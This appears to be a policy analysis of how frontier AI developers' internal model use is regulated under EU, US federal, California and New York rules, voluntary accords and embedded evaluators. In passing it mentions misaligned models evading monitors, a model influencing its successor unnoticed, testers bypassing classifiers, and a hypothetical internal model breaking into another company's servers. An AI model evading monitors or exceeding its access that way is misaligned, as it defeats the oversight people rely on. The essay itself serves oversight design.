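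His best argument is that, under the narrow reading, the Act would cover a simple internal system built on a specialized model but not one built on the company's most capable general model. This should count for a lot, because EU courts consider a law's purpose when its wording is unclear. Even under the broad reading, Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before staff begin using the system.

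The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. For each model the code covers, signatories must report how they have used it, including to develop or evaluate other models. They must also report how they plan to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. An unsold model could therefore appear in the report on a model that the company sells.

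Under the Act and the code, developers must manage systemic risks over a covered model's whole life, including the months before release. A company clearly has these duties while its staff are testing a model it plans to sell, but oddly, if it plans never to sell the model, it has them only if the broad reading is right.

### The White House Accord and Congress

The US government has relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

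1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies have since agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

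| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

Because the controls apply during training, a company can't avoid them by never releasing a model. In this respect the accord, a two-page set of voluntary promises, covers more than the June order. But the auditors have no deadline, and each company hires its own. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports a sterner message from the task force, which told developers in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".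 It isn't clear what the task force could do to a company that didn't comply, since the accord creates no new legal requirements.

Two proposals in Congress would affect internal use. One, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would let regulators demand a developer's code, data and model parameters. But Kwon and Casper found that regulators could enforce it only against systems released outside the company, and would already have to know which companies to investigate. Bills that haven't passed by January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins, will have to be reintroduced.

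The second proposal, the Great American AI Act, is still a discussion draft by members of both parties. It would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek notes that it could conflict with some of California's proposed rules. It might also override parts of SB 53. Unless the federal framework included similar duties, the United States could lose its only binding rules on internal use.

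### Developers' own thresholds

Some developers have also set thresholds for AI research ability in their safety policies. Pistillo quotes versions from 2025.

| Developer | The ability it watches for |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Speeding up AI research, including research that improves the system itself |
| Anthropic, lower threshold | Fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
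| Anthropic, higher threshold | Dramatically speeding up "effective scaling", the combined gains from more compute and better methods |
| Google, lower threshold | Making AI progress substantially faster than it has been historically |
| Google, higher threshold | Fully automating any Google team that works on AI capabilities, at a similar cost |

Crossing a threshold generally commits the company to stronger security or safeguards. The thresholds apply to a model's abilities, so they can cover a model that is only ever used inside the company. But each developer wrote its own thresholds, can rewrite them, and judges whether a model has crossed them. That judgment can be hard even for well-informed people. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August report, it thought the models from July might already have passed the company's early warning threshold.

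SB 53 gives these policies some legal force, because a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a company would probably worry much more about a public finding that it had broken its promise than about the fine.

### Fixed limits

A red line is a limit that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if a system crosses it. An international group of AI scientists has proposed that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether such limits were a good idea, and even supporters thought they would be hard to apply.

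Their first objection was that a red line is hard to define. The danger they had in mind, runaway self-improvement, is too abstract to measure. A test score is easy to measure, but a developer could cross that line without creating much danger, or create danger without crossing it. Even a fairly concrete limit, such as a doubling of the pace of AI progress, can be hard to apply. METR's estimate for Anthropic was too uncertain to show whether the company had crossed that line. The scientists' wording, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy, since a manager could comply by clicking "approve" before every training run.

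A researcher at a frontier developer said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules, and others thought enforcement would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. These fears seem exaggerated for now. Only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, so inspectors could concentrate on them and their data centers. The fears would become more realistic if better algorithms let many small groups do the same work.

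The objection about timing is harder to answer. A limit can come so early that it blocks useful research, or too late to be of use. One interviewee thought AI might reach any threshold people set now without much happening, and that the threshold would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. OpenAI's automated research intern is a possible example, since a red line at that level would have stopped the company's work in September 2026, and no disaster has followed so far. But laws can also be very slow. New York's law takes effect about a year after it was signed, and at the recent rate of progress, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about eightfold in that time.

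A former frontier researcher called fixed limits "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". One important advantage of a simple rule is that it leaves executives less room to talk themselves into an exception when a rival is about to overtake them.

How much harm a badly placed limit does depends on what happens when a system crosses it. If crossing it triggers an indefinite ban, a false alarm could do extreme harm. If it triggers a 30-day review during which staff go back to the previous model, a false alarm might set research back only about 10 days, by the same arithmetic as for Amodei's waiting period. A government could therefore set the limit early, accept some false alarms, and decide whether to impose a longer halt only after seeing the evidence.

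### What developers could disclose

Almost all the interviewees favored some kind of transparency. Five clearly preferred it to rigid limits, often saying so unprompted. They mostly wanted companies to report how far they had automated AI research and to let outsiders see more of their internal use. The American Enterprise Institute similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

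Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, turn this general idea into a list of questions.

| Category | Examples of what developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; how internal models differ from public ones; the share of internal AI use that goes to internal models |
| Uses | What tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
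| Safeguards | How the company monitors the models; whether it has tried to fool its own monitors; results of tests for misalignment |
| Governance | Who has access; which uses the company forbids; what it plans to do if a model behaves badly |

They would apply these questions to any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. This definition is sensible because a company could otherwise leave a model out of its reports by offering it to customers, even though the model's work on the company's code would be just as risky.

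Disclosure has drawbacks. Rivals could infer from information about capabilities that a new training run is under way, and if they saw a company shift compute into internal research, they might do the same. Descriptions of how staff use a model could reveal valuable methods, and admitting that people review few of the model's changes could be embarrassing. Details of the safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model get around them.

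Charnock and colleagues think companies can reduce most of these costs by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. For example, a company could tell auditors immediately which models are related to each other and tell the public after a short delay. It could report test scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They acknowledge that embarrassment would remain a problem but argue that a company benefits from discovering dangerous practices early.

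Their evidence for the benefits comes mostly from cases where outsiders had close access, not from published reports. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found ways around classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the classifiers. A published summary would probably have revealed none of these flaws.

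Some of the proposed figures would still be very useful to the public. For example, the share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews indicates how easily a model could influence its successor unnoticed. Publishing that share would also reveal much less to a rival than describing the changes. The suggested tests of research ability may soon be less informative, since the best models already score near the top.

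### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator can check a company's answers against its internal records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR employees had access similar to that of Anthropic staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

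Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't send them away. METR, by contrast, works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and it has no power to stop the company from using a model.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Four groups are less likely than one to miss a problem, but if each sees only its own part of the company, they might all miss one that spans several parts. METR works inside both companies, so it can compare them, but it must also keep each one's secrets from the other.

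Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, because staff are often the only people who know which records to request. This is why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers attracted so much attention. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust". OpenAI said on October 9 that an investigation had found they broke its policies on sensitive information.

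All three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because they haven't seen the messages or the policies. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff send to an outside organization, even one it works with. But the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. This could happen whichever side is right, since other employees can't be sure what they're allowed to share either.

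SB 53 would protect few conversations of this kind. It protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not when they report them to a private evaluator. Extending this protection to reports made to evaluators that a company has formally admitted would be a small change to the law and would make embedded evaluation considerably more reliable.

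### When the best evidence also helps rivals

Redactions like Anthropic's to METR's assessment will probably happen again, because the facts that best show how fast a company is automating its research, such as which methods worked and what still slows it down, are also the ones competitors most want to know.

Delayed publication solves only part of the problem. After a year or so, most of the details would be of little use to rivals, and outside researchers could check whether the evaluators had judged the evidence well, which would help people decide whether to trust them. But at the pace of Anthropic's recent releases, the models described would by then be about four generations old, and it would be too late to prevent harm from them.

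Someone therefore has to see the full evidence while it is current. At the moment, METR can examine Anthropic's internal records but can only publish its opinion. California can impose fines, but it receives summaries written by the company. Kwon and Casper's circular problem persists because neither METR nor California has both access to the records and the power to impose penalties.

Government specialists could read the same unredacted evidence as the embedded evaluators at the company's offices, without taking copies. Wijk and colleagues worked in roughly this way at OpenAI. The specialists and the evaluators could each publish a conclusion and a list of the kinds of evidence the company had withheld. If they disagreed, the public would at least know that the redacted material could be interpreted in more than one way.

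Companies have reason to be wary of this, because more people would know their secrets and some of them might later work for a rival. The government can also misjudge what it sees, as Anthropic thinks it did when it forced the company to withdraw Fable 5. A company that expects to be misjudged may try to record less. But these are better reasons to give officials proper expertise and companies a quick appeal than to limit officials to summaries.

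Oversight can work without publishing everything if someone independent can see the evidence and someone with authority will listen to them. The METR arrangement gives an independent reviewer fairly good access to the evidence, but it does almost nothing to ensure that anyone with authority will listen.

### A model used for four months and never sold

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco, with staff in New York and Dublin, has signed the accord and the EU's code of practice. It finishes training a model in January 2027. From February 1 to May 31, employees in all three offices use the model to write training code and label data for its successor. They then switch to the successor, and the company never sells the old model. Four months is longer than usual, though Mythos Preview came close to that. METR found in early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months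 ahead of public ones.

| Source of the duty | What the company must do | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| California | Manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and send the state a summary of any assessment | Officials get a confidential summary about every three months |
| New York | Much the same, and register as a developer | The same, plus the fact that the company is covered |
| EU, if the Act covers internal use | Manage systemic risks once the Dublin staff start using the model, and report on it | Regulators learn about the model itself |
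| EU, if it doesn't | Nothing specific to this model | Possibly a mention in the report on its successor |
| US federal law | Nothing specific to internal use | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Maintain controls, and let an auditor check them | The auditor and board committee see the results, with no fixed date |
| The company's own policy | Test the model against its threshold for AI research | Whatever the company publishes |

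If the last quarterly summary went to California on January 31, the next is due around April 30. By then the model has been in use for three months and has one month left. The summary has to describe the company's assessment of risk but doesn't have to list its models, so an official could read it without realizing that this model existed. When the following summary arrives at the end of July, the successor has been in use for two months and has already been trained on any mistakes in its data.

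Suppose that in March the model breaks into another company's servers, and nobody is hurt. If California treats this as it treated the attack on Hugging Face, the developer has no duty to report it there. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies only if the incident meets the state's definition. The White House task force expects a report but cannot fine the developer for failing to provide one.

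The company can also change its legal duties without making the model any safer or changing what the model did from February to May. If it keeps both the model and its output away from the Dublin office, it can probably avoid the AI Act even on the broad reading. If it instead decides in June to sell the model, California requires it to publish a report on the model by the day of release, and the EU's rules clearly apply, including to how it managed risks before release.
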